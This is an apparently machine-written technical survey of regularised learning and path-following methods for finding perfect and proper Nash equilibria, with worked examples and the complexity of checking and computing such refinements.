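Fixed regularisation also helps when payoffs are noisy. Follow the regularised leader, a common family of methods, chooses a regularised best reply to the total of all past payoffs. As this total grows, the regularisation has less effect. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves that with random payoff shocks, these methods bring every player's strategy arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, in any game. They can converge only to a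 pure Nash equilibrium, so they cannot converge in matching pennies, which has none. In the experiments of *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025), adding a pull towards an anchor strategy steadied such methods when they estimated payoffs from sampled play.

### Reducing τ in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the regularised equilibrium is unique for every τ > 0. The path therefore has no turning points, so τ can be decreased steadily to zero, and there is no other branch for learning to settle on.

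*The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022) combines optimistic updates with shrinking regularisation in zero-sum game trees. After T updates, both the sum of the players' regrets and the distance to the nearest Nash equilibrium are roughly of order 1/T. Unlike earlier proofs for entropy-based updates, its proof does not require the game to have a unique Nash equilibrium.

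The result applies to the players' last strategies. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for poker, adjusts the strategy at each information set according to accumulated regrets. Its usual guarantee covers only the average of all strategies so far. Averaging is awkward when a neural network represents the strategy, because averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their strategies. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), magnetic mirror descent can match CFR in small games if its entropy term falls to zero.

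### Moving the reference strategy

The second scheme solves the regularised game at a fixed τ, makes the solution the new reference strategy, and repeats. This is a proximal-point method, a standard optimisation technique that replaces a difficult problem with a series of easier ones, each penalising distance from the previous solution. When the solution equals the reference strategy, the penalty has zero slope, so no player can gain by deviating in the original game. The solution is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium, even though τ stays fixed.

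With entropy regularisation, each round adds the current payoff difference between two choices, divided by τ, to their log-odds. If a is worse than b by d in every round, the odds of a relative to b fall by a factor of exp(kd/τ) over k rounds. Repeating the regularised problem k times therefore has an effect similar to increasing λ to k/τ, but each round can use a τ large enough for stable learning. The solutions do not follow the logit path, because each one also depends on payoffs from earlier rounds.

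Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove convergence for a version that solves each round with magnetic mirror descent. Let D(z*, z) be the divergence from a Nash equilibrium z* to a profile z, which for entropy regularisation is the relative entropy Σ z*(a) ln(z*(a)/z(a)). If z is the old reference and z′ the new solution, then

D(z*, z) ≥ D(z*, z′) + D(z′, z).

Every round therefore brings the players strictly closer to z*, unless they have already reached an equilibrium.

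The theorem assumes that z* lies where the regularisation is smooth, which for entropy means that z* gives every choice positive probability. This assumption also implies that the limit is a perfect equilibrium. The divergence D(z*, z) can't increase, but it would go to infinity if any probability in z went to zero. The limit is therefore totally mixed, and every totally mixed Nash equilibrium is perfect. However, many games have no totally mixed equilibrium, and refinements matter most when the equilibrium leaves some choices unused.

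### Which equilibrium each scheme reaches

A zero-sum game similar to the running example shows the difference. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player receives the opposite amounts:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | 0 |
| Second row | −2 | −1 |

The row player always does best with the first row. The column player is then indifferent, but gains one unit more from the first column if the row player slips. Only the first column is therefore perfect. With entropy regularisation and a uniform starting reference, the two schemes give these probabilities:

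| Round | τ in the first scheme | Second row, reducing τ | First column, reducing τ | Second row, moving the reference at τ = 1 | First column, moving the reference at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.176 | 0.544 | 0.176 | 0.544 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.523 | 0.043 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.501 | 0.009 | 0.557 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.558 |

Both schemes reach a Nash equilibrium, but neither reaches the perfect one. With vanishing entropy, the column player ends up mixing evenly, for the same reason as on the logit path. With a moving reference, the first column keeps the log-odds it gained in earlier rounds, so its probability never falls. But the row player's mistakes shrink by a roughly constant factor per round, so the total gain in log-odds is finite and the probability stays below one.

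The endpoint of the second scheme also depends on τ. It is almost exactly 0.5 when τ is very small and approaches 0.610 as τ grows. A τ chosen for numerical stability therefore helps determine which equilibrium the players reach.

### Adding mistakes to the learning process

Bernasconi and colleagues reach a perfect equilibrium by forcing mistakes. They use Selten's definition for game trees, also known as extensive-form perfect equilibrium, in which every move has a minimum probability ε. Their regularisation applies entropy to the part of each probability above ε. With n moves at an information set, the reply is

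(1 − nε) × (logit probability) + ε.

For every positive τ and ε, the altered game has a unique equilibrium that changes smoothly with both. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the limit is extensive-form perfect if τ shrinks faster than a sufficiently high power of ε, the same kind of rate condition as for the perturbed logit path. They also show that reducing ε to zero before τ can lead to an imperfect equilibrium.

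Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm works in phases. Each phase runs optimistic updates on one altered game and passes its final strategies to the next phase, where τ and ε are smaller. Later phases are exponentially longer because learning slows down as τ shrinks. The sum of the players' regrets falls in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, but they give no rate at which the strategies approach the perfect equilibrium.

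They tested the algorithm on Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Kuhn poker, which is even smaller than Leduc. Their main measure was the average regret at an information set, calculated as if play had reached it. The algorithm beat CFR by orders of magnitude on this measure. On ordinary regret, it did better than CFR in Kuhn poker, about the same in Leduc and worse in Goofspiel. The experiments used τ = ε², which fully breaks only ties that depend on a single mistake.

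Another approach combines minimum probabilities with a moving reference. Suppose each row in the zero-sum example has a minimum probability of 0.01. The first column then keeps an advantage of at least 0.01, so each round adds at least 0.01/τ to its log-odds. At τ = 1, the column player needs over 400 rounds to intend the first column with probability 0.99. The regularisation no longer has to vanish faster than the mistakes, but the players need enough rounds before the mistakes shrink. If the minimum probability halved every 100 rounds, the total gain in log-odds would be finite, and the intended probability of the first column would level off at about 0.90.

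In *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) build this combination into CFR, penalising squared distance from the reference instead of using entropy. They prove that, for fixed ε, the strategies converge to an equilibrium of the perturbed game if each round runs long enough. To approach a perfect equilibrium, the algorithm reduces ε whenever the largest regret at any information set falls below a threshold, and reduces the threshold by the same factor.

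The tests covered seven versions of four zero-sum games, with up to 34,952 information sets. With ε fixed at 0.1, regret at information sets fell quickly, but the strategies remained far from a Nash equilibrium. With ε fixed at 0.001, progress was slower, and in the smaller Goofspiel game this regret did not fall. The adaptive version, which usually lowered ε from 0.1 to 0.001 or less, did well on both measures in every game.

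In games like the zero-sum example, the column player could pass the test for reducing ε while still mixing, because their regret cannot exceed the probability of the second row. The initial threshold was larger than ε in all seven test games, which is high enough to allow this. This is less of a problem in practice because Ren and colleagues used small penalty weights, at most 0.01. With a weight of 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 is enough to move the column player entirely to the first column in one round.

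### Regularised learning with neural networks

The best-known early system with a moving reference was DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues built in 2022 to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. In DeepNash, a neural network computes a player's strategy, called a policy, from what the player has observed. The algorithm, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), subtracts a penalty from a player's payoff when the player's policy departs from a reference policy, and it periodically resets the reference.

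NashPG, by Yu and colleagues, keeps the moving reference but learns with a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network over many games to make moves with better results more likely. Each player maximises expected payoff minus α times the relative entropy between the current and reference policies, averaged over the information sets reached in play. Here α plays the role of τ. After a fixed number of updates, the current policy becomes the new reference.

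NashPG itself has no convergence guarantee. The equilibria of the test games may all leave some choices unused, each round ends before the players reach its exact solution, and the penalty depends on which information sets the players visit. This dependence also limits what NashPG can learn about unlikely situations, because information sets that the players almost never reach have almost no effect on the objective.

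Yu and colleagues tested NashPG on seven zero-sum games, from Kuhn poker, with 12 information sets, to Battleship, with at least 10³⁵. In every game except Kuhn poker, each NashPG run had 25 rounds of 10,000 updates, and magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference had the same total of 250,000 updates. In the four games small enough for regret to be measured exactly, NashPG's regret was comparable to or lower than that of the other methods.

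In the three larger games they trained an opponent to exploit each policy. Such an opponent may miss the best reply, so the result is only a lower bound on the true regret. They therefore also let NashPG play 1,024 games against each rival in each of five runs. NFSP and PSRO, two of the rivals, are older methods that train best replies to mixtures of past policies. The table shows NashPG's average payoff per game, with standard deviations across runs:

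| Game | Against the fixed reference | Against R-NaD | Against NFSP | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.008 ± 0.035 | 0.163 ± 0.041 | 0.119 ± 0.050 | 0.153 ± 0.046 |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.104 ± 0.064 | 0.163 ± 0.012 | 0.149 ± 0.015 |
| Battleship | 0.004 ± 0.007 | 0.107 ± 0.008 | 0.174 ± 0.017 | 0.092 ± 0.008 |

The advantage over a fixed reference is clear only in poker. In Liar's Dice and Battleship it is smaller than the variation between runs.

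For both schemes, the final regret in Kuhn and Leduc poker was highest when α was very small or very large. A small α left learning exposed to sampling noise, while a large α biased the result when the reference was fixed but only slowed progress when the reference moved. A value of 0.2 worked well for all three regularised methods.

Yu and colleagues also gave R-NaD the same policy-gradient updates as NashPG. This made R-NaD worse in some of the smallest games but much better in the larger ones, where it performed nearly as well as NashPG. So in large games, most of the difference between the two methods came from the updates within each round.

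Real plays of a game can also take a lot of computation, for instance in a detailed simulation of a computer network under attack. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) train a neural network to simulate the game and then let the players learn mostly from simulated play. The simulator needs both players' actions, since otherwise it can't separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. They chose R-NaD because it converges to a Nash equilibrium under ideal conditions, whereas a fixed reference leads only to an equilibrium of the regularised game. In five benchmark games, the simulator improved results early in training for the same number of real plays.

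### Games that are not zero-sum

In general games, the regularised equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only when τ is large enough. For example, the coordination game that pays 1 for matching has more than one regularised equilibrium when τ is below 1/2. A learning process that only lowers τ, such as simple annealing, jumps to another branch or fails to settle when it reaches a turning point.

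A regularised game with special structure can have a unique equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies games in which each player chooses a quantity and receives a share of a common benefit plus an individual reward. The paper's regularisation makes the game's potential strictly concave, so the regularised game has one equilibrium, which is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game. The matching game also has a potential, but it is not concave when τ is small.

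Players who learn from their payoffs can also leave an equilibrium on the path. In the matching game, once τ is below 1/2, a player who chooses A slightly more than half the time gives the other a reason to do the same, and both move away from the even mixture. These players therefore cannot follow the even mixture as τ falls, although a predictor-corrector program can.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, give conditions under which players who move gradually towards a smoothed best reply can approach a mixed equilibrium. If the equilibrium meets a stability condition throughout its neighbourhood, players who start nearby can approach it to any accuracy, with an error of order 1/√T after T updates. If it fails a weaker version of the condition at the equilibrium itself, some of these learning processes cannot settle within a certain distance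 of it, however small their steps. When an equilibrium meets the full condition, no nearby joint change benefits every player, ignoring the parts of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. The even mixture in the matching game allows such a change, because both players gain by moving towards A together.

Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, find a similar limit for learning rules that use a filter to add a memory or prediction of payoffs to the replicator equation. Some mixed Nash equilibria remain unstable whichever stable filter is used. A related rule can instead stabilise an entropy-regularised equilibrium in any game with smooth payoffs.

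The sampling method ADIDAS was the first attempt to follow the logit path by learning in large general games. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*. The method starts from uniform play and lowers τ in steps, using gradient descent at each step to reduce the sum of the players' regrets in the regularised game. They prove that, with exact gradients, it reaches the limiting logit equilibrium if the path has no branch points or turning points and each solution is close enough to the next. They acknowledge that even generic games can have turning points.

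ADIDAS avoids storing the whole game by sampling the players' choices, but this introduces a bias. In one of their examples, the row player has three choices and the column player mixes evenly between two:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −2 |
| Third | −2 | 1 |

The first row is best, with an expected payoff of 0 compared with −0.5 for each of the others. But the best reply to any single sampled column is either the second or the third row, so the average of these best replies puts no probability on the first. Regularisation reduces this bias. At τ = 1, averaging the logit replies to single samples gives the first row probability 0.26, whereas the correct reply gives it 0.45. At τ = 10, the two values are 0.342 and 0.345. Sampling therefore becomes less reliable as τ falls and the path approaches the original game.

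Because of this bias, ADIDAS is not guaranteed to converge when it samples, but it found approximate equilibria in games with up to seven players and 21 choices each, including one in which the choices were 21 programs for playing the board game Diplomacy. In 2023, Gemp and colleagues replaced the regret with a measure that sampling can estimate without bias. In a regularised equilibrium, all of a player's choices have the same payoff once the slope of the entropy term is included, and the new measure is the squared size of any remaining differences. Squaring one noisy estimate would give a biased result, so they multiply two independent estimates. The measure can have saddle points, which slowed gradient descent in some of their test games.

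## Checking the endpoint and the cost of finding it

Path-following programs and learning methods usually report success as low regret, and Gambit's logit solver uses it as its stopping rule. Low regret shows that the output is an approximate Nash equilibrium, but not whether it satisfies a refinement. In the running example, T with an even mixture of L and R has zero regret, although L weakly dominates R.

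A strategy profile with low regret can be far from every exact Nash equilibrium. If one choice pays 1 and another pays 0.99999999, a player who always takes the second has a regret of 10⁻⁸, but the only equilibrium is to always take the first. Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014) point out in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* that in some games, low regret guarantees that an exact equilibrium is nearby only when the regret is so small that writing it down takes exponentially many digits. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish "almost" equilibria, which have low regret, from "near" equilibria, which lie close to an exact one. For perfect and proper equilibria they use only the "near" notion, because these refinements are limits of sequences and low regret has no reasonable counterpart for them.

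### A test for two players

With two players, testing for perfection means checking that neither strategy is weakly dominated. A linear program can do this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, as Miltersen (2008) notes in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*. Let y* be player 2's equilibrium strategy. The program maximises

Σₐ [u₂(a, y) − u₂(a, y*)]

over all mixed strategies y that satisfy u₂(a, y) ≥ u₂(a, y*) for every pure strategy a of player 1. Since y* itself meets these constraints, the maximum is at least zero. If it is zero, no strategy weakly dominates y*. If it is positive, the solution y does.

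At the endpoint of the logit path in the running example, y* gives L probability 1/2. Let q be the probability of L in y. Against T, every strategy earns 0, so the constraint always holds. Against B, the constraint requires q ≥ 1/2. The objective, q − 1/2, reaches its maximum of 1/2 at q = 1, so L dominates y* and the endpoint is not perfect. For the equilibrium (T, L), the constraint against B becomes q ≥ 1 and the maximum is zero, so L passes the test. T also passes, because it always earns more than B.

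A successful test also produces evidence that anyone can check. The solution to the dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, gives a positive weight to each of player 1's choices. When the maximum is zero, these weights, scaled to add up to one, form a totally mixed strategy to which y* is a best reply. For L, equal weights on T and B work. As in the first section's argument, shifting a vanishing share of player 1's probability to these weights gives the sequence that Selten's condition requires.

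The result depends only on which choices a strategy uses, so small errors in the probabilities don't matter. But the user must decide which tiny probabilities to treat as zero, then confirm that the rounded profile is still a Nash equilibrium.

Many equilibria can pass the test. If two players each have n choices, and both get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the game has 2ⁿ − 1 Nash equilibria (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026, *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*). All of them are perfect, because every choice is a best reply to uniform play. With 20 choices each, the game has over a million perfect equilibria. The test also cannot rule out equilibria that are perfect but not proper, such as the one that Gambit's documented run reaches. Miltersen did not know whether properness is easy to check with two players, but Zhang and colleagues report that checking it is NP-hard.

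### Why the test fails with three players

Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2010) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements* that checking whether a given Nash equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard in games with three or more players. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

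A short proof in Miltersen's earlier note uses player 1's minmax value, the lowest expected payoff to which players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 by mixing independently. Christian Borgs and colleagues had shown that approximating this value is NP-hard. The proof starts with any three-player game and a number r, and adds a choice, Out, for each player. If anyone chooses Out, player 1 gets r. Otherwise player 1 gets the payoff from the original game. Players 2 and 3 always get 0, so everyone choosing Out is a Nash equilibrium.

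If player 1 switches from Out to another strategy, the payoff to player 1 changes only if both opponents slip. If the minmax value is below r, the opponents' slips can follow the strategies that hold player 1 to that value, so Out is a best reply and the equilibrium is perfect. If the minmax value is above r, player 1 has a better reply than Out however the opponents slip, so the equilibrium is not perfect. A fast test for perfection would therefore also be a fast test of whether the minmax value is above or below r.

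For example, suppose players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails. Player 1 names a side and gets 0 if both opponents chose it, and 1 otherwise. The opponents do best by each tossing a fair coin, which gives a minmax value of 3/4. The equilibrium in which everyone chooses Out is therefore perfect if r = 0.8 but not if r = 0.7. If the opponents could coordinate their mistakes, they would choose two heads or two tails with equal probability and hold player 1 to 1/2, and the equilibrium would pass for both values of r. A linear program can find the best coordinated mistakes, so the difficulty comes from requiring them to be independent.

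*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a sharper result that Hansen proved in 2019. Checking whether an equilibrium of a three-player game is perfect is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP and may be harder, because nobody knows whether a solution always has a short description. There may therefore be no short proof that a given perfect equilibrium is perfect.

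### What a stored sequence can certify

A path-following program passes through many totally mixed profiles on its way to the endpoint. The user can store these profiles and check whether the endpoint's strategies are best replies to each one. With two players, if the check succeeds for even one profile, the endpoint is proved perfect by the same argument.

With three players, a strategy that is a best reply at one mistake probability may not be a best reply at smaller ones. In the earlier three-player example, B is player 1's best reply if each opponent makes a mistake with probability 0.8, but T is better whenever that probability is below 2/3. Testing at smaller and smaller probabilities gives stronger evidence if the strategy keeps passing, but the best reply could still change below the smallest one tested.

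A formula for the sequence can settle the matter. If each opponent slips with probability ε, the advantage of T is 2ε − 3ε², which is positive for every ε between 0 and 2/3. If all the probabilities are polynomials in ε, the user can compare payoffs by their coefficients, as the symbolic pivoting methods do. The user can guess such a formula from stored profiles and then check it exactly. For example, if a probability falls a hundredfold each time ε falls tenfold, it is probably proportional to ε².

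An endpoint can fail the check and still be perfect, because a different sequence of profiles may support it. For example, the even mixture at the end of Gambit's documented run is perfect in the normal form but is not a best reply to the profiles just before it.

### How small the mistakes must be

Some methods compute an ε-perfect profile for one small ε and stop. Etessami and colleagues prove that for any game and any distance δ, there is an ε small enough that every ε-perfect profile lies within δ of a perfect equilibrium. If this were false for some game and δ, there would be ε-perfect profiles, with ε going to zero, that all stay farther than δ from every perfect equilibrium. A subsequence of them would converge, and its limit would be perfect by definition, a contradiction.

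In the running example, an ε-perfect profile gives B and R probability at most ε each, so ε = δ is small enough. For a game with n players, m pure strategies in total and whole-number payoffs between −M and M, Etessami and colleagues show that it is enough to have

ε ≤ min(δ, 1/M)^(n^(cm³)),

where c is a constant that they don't specify. Suppose c were 1, and take three players with two choices each, payoffs up to 100 and δ = 0.01. The bound would then have more than 10¹⁰³ zeros after the decimal point. The bound covers the worst game of each size, and most games need nothing like it. But without an analysis of the particular game, a small ε such as 10⁻⁶ does not guarantee that a perfect equilibrium is close.

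Nobody could write this number out, but a short calculation defines it. Starting from 0.01 and squaring 343 times gives a number below the bound. Etessami and colleagues use repeated squaring to determine how hard it is to find a perfect equilibrium.

### The cost of finding some equilibrium

Every finite game has an equilibrium, so NP-hardness is the wrong measure of how hard it is to find one. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, explains that if finding an equilibrium were NP-hard, every logical formula with no solution would have a short proof that it has none, which specialists consider very unlikely.

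The class PPAD consists of search problems that reduce to one called End of the Line. This problem concerns a network of 2ⁿ points in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program computes any point's neighbours. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another point where some line starts or ends. Such a point must exist, but following the line to it can take exponentially many steps. The Lemke-Howson path is a line of this kind, so finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD. In 2006, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that this problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in the class. The same holds for finding a perfect equilibrium with two players, since exact pivoting methods exist for it too.

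With three or more players, the exact probabilities may be irrational, so the goal is to approximate them. The class FIXPₐ covers approximating, to any requested accuracy, a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima. Etessami and colleagues prove that finding a profile within δ of a perfect equilibrium is complete for this class, just as it is for a Nash equilibrium. Their function replaces each probability xᵢ(a) with

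max{xᵢ(a) + uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − tᵢ, ε},

where the number tᵢ makes player i's probabilities add up to one. At a fixed point, every choice with probability above ε earns exactly tᵢ, and the others earn at most tᵢ, so the profile is ε-perfect. Using the tiny ε from repeated squaring places every fixed point close to a perfect equilibrium. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) extends such results to sequential, perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria of game trees.

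Approximating a perfect equilibrium is thus no harder than approximating a Nash equilibrium, apart from a polynomial factor, even though checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard. This is possible because a method of finding one can be designed to produce an equilibrium together with its supporting mistakes, while a method of checking must work for any equilibrium, including those whose supporting mistakes are hard to find.

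### The cost of finding the one at the end of a path

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and its hardest problems are called PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding the endpoint of linear tracing is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. The same is true of finding the endpoint of van den Elzen and Talman's algorithm when it starts from uniform play, which is a perfect equilibrium, and of finding each equilibrium that Lemke-Howson can reach.

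The proof begins with a version of End of the Line in which the task is to find the end of the line that starts at the given point. Any computation with limited memory can be made reversible, so that each state determines both the next state and the previous one. The states are points in a network, the computation is a line through them, and the answer is at the far end of that line. Finding that end is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

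Goldberg and colleagues then turn the lines into thin tubes that wind through a cube. They define a function F₁ that moves every point between the tubes towards one corner of the cube and has fixed points only at the ends of tubes. A simpler function F₀ has no tubes and a single fixed point near that corner, where the chosen tube begins. The homotopy changes F₀ into F₁. Between the tubes, F₀, F₁ and every function along the way move points in the same direction, so no fixed point can appear there. By Browder's theorem, a connected set of fixed points links F₀ to F₁. This set cannot leave the tube, so it leads to the tube's far end.

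The last step encodes these functions in a two-player game. Two strategies act as a switch between F₀ and F₁, and a bonus that shrinks along the tracing path moves the switch. Lemke-Howson can start from any pure strategy, so the game for that algorithm contains two copies of the construction, at least one of which excludes the starting strategy.

The cube needs three dimensions because lines in a plane may cross. The usual way to remove a crossing keeps the same ends but changes which ones are connected to each other. This makes no difference when any end will do, but it invalidates a proof about one particular end.

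In a variation of the construction, the tube alternates between layers where fixed points exist only for t below 1/4 and layers where they exist only for t above 3/4, so the path can reverse direction in t exponentially many times. Goldberg and colleagues do not analyse the logit path, but they suggest that PSPACE-completeness is a general feature of homotopy methods.

Savani and von Stengel (2006) had shown in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* that Lemke-Howson can take exponentially many steps, whichever label it drops first. In a version of their games where the two players have different numbers of strategies, testing possible sets of strategies the players might use also takes exponential time on average. The PSPACE result is stronger in that it covers other algorithms too. If some problems in PSPACE require exponential time, no algorithm can find the Lemke-Howson endpoint quickly in every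 game.

Goldberg and colleagues use their result to criticise tracing as a theory of how players select an equilibrium. Rational players who relied on it might have to solve a PSPACE-complete problem to learn which equilibrium to expect. Someone who needs a perfect equilibrium, but not a particular one, does not face this difficulty, because they can use the endpoint of a different path.

### What this means for ordinary games

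These results make it unlikely that any method is fast on every game, but they do not predict how long a particular game will take. The hard examples for Lemke-Howson come from cyclic polytopes, whose corners have coordinates of the form (t, t², …, t^d). With d = 20 and integer t up to 40, the largest coordinate is about 10³², so ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent the points exactly. Ickstadt and colleagues call such games numerically brittle because their payoffs need high precision to preserve the structure, and they consider these games unlikely to arise in practice.

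*An experimental analysis of Lemke-Howson algorithm* (2008) found that on uniformly random games, the number of steps grew roughly as the seventh power of the game's size, so doubling the size multiplied the steps by about 128. This limited the standard algorithm to a few hundred choices per player. A better choice of the first pivot made the growth linear and allowed games with well over 1,000 choices per player. But applications with game trees have many exact ties, which uniformly random games lack.

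### Proper equilibria: the 2026 results

Zhang and colleagues showed that finding a normal-form proper equilibrium of a game tree is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXPₐ-complete with more, the same as finding a Nash equilibrium. The question had been open for almost two decades. Their result relies on the method described earlier, which ranks single decisions instead of plans.

The result does not extend to general polytope games, in which linear inequalities define each player's set of strategies and the corners of that set are the pure strategies. Game trees in sequence form are a special case of these games. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium of a general polytope game is NP-hard, even when the two players have identical payoffs. Their proof starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether plus and minus signs can make a list of whole numbers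 add up to zero. This works for 1, 2 and 3, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, but not for 1, 1 and 4.

In their game, player 1 chooses either a special option or a pure strategy with a total of at most 1. Apart from a small term that does not affect the ranking, the payoff is −1/2 for the special option and the total for a pure strategy. The best strategies have a total of 1. If the numbers can be balanced, the mistakes that lose the least payoff have a total of 0, and properness makes them far more likely than the special option. If not, the special option loses the least, because every other total is −1 or less. Player 2's best choice depends on which mistake is more likely, so player 2's strategy in any proper equilibrium solves the partition problem. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first natural class of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

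Polynomial-time algorithms already existed for finding sequential, quasi-perfect, normal-form proper and Selten's perfect equilibria in two-player zero-sum game trees. In November 2026, Ganzfried extended this list to extensive-form proper equilibria in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, crediting ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof. Extensive-form properness ranks the moves at each information set while holding all other behaviour fixed, including the player's own later mistakes.

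Suppose a player can choose Out and get 1, or choose In and then pick G for 1 or B for 0. Because In risks a later mistake, an extensive-form proper equilibrium requires Out and a plan to pick G after In. A normal-form proper equilibrium also allows In followed by G, because that plan pays as much as Out.

The algorithm applies a ranking like Kohlberg and Mertens's at each information set, using m² extra variables for m moves. It then finds a solution whose formula remains valid for every smaller ε and takes the limits of the move probabilities. In the example, In has probability ε/(1 + ε), and In followed by G has probability ε/(1 + ε)². Both tend to 0, but their ratio, which is the probability of G after In, is 1/(1 + ε) and tends to 1, so the limit correctly gives G probability 1 after In.

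The output can include these formulas, which prove that the equilibrium is proper, so no separate test is needed. But the starting ε can be very small. It is about 2 × 10⁻²² for ten equations with polynomials of degree two and coefficients up to ten. Ganzfried claims polynomial time but not practical speed, and leaves an efficient implementation to future work.
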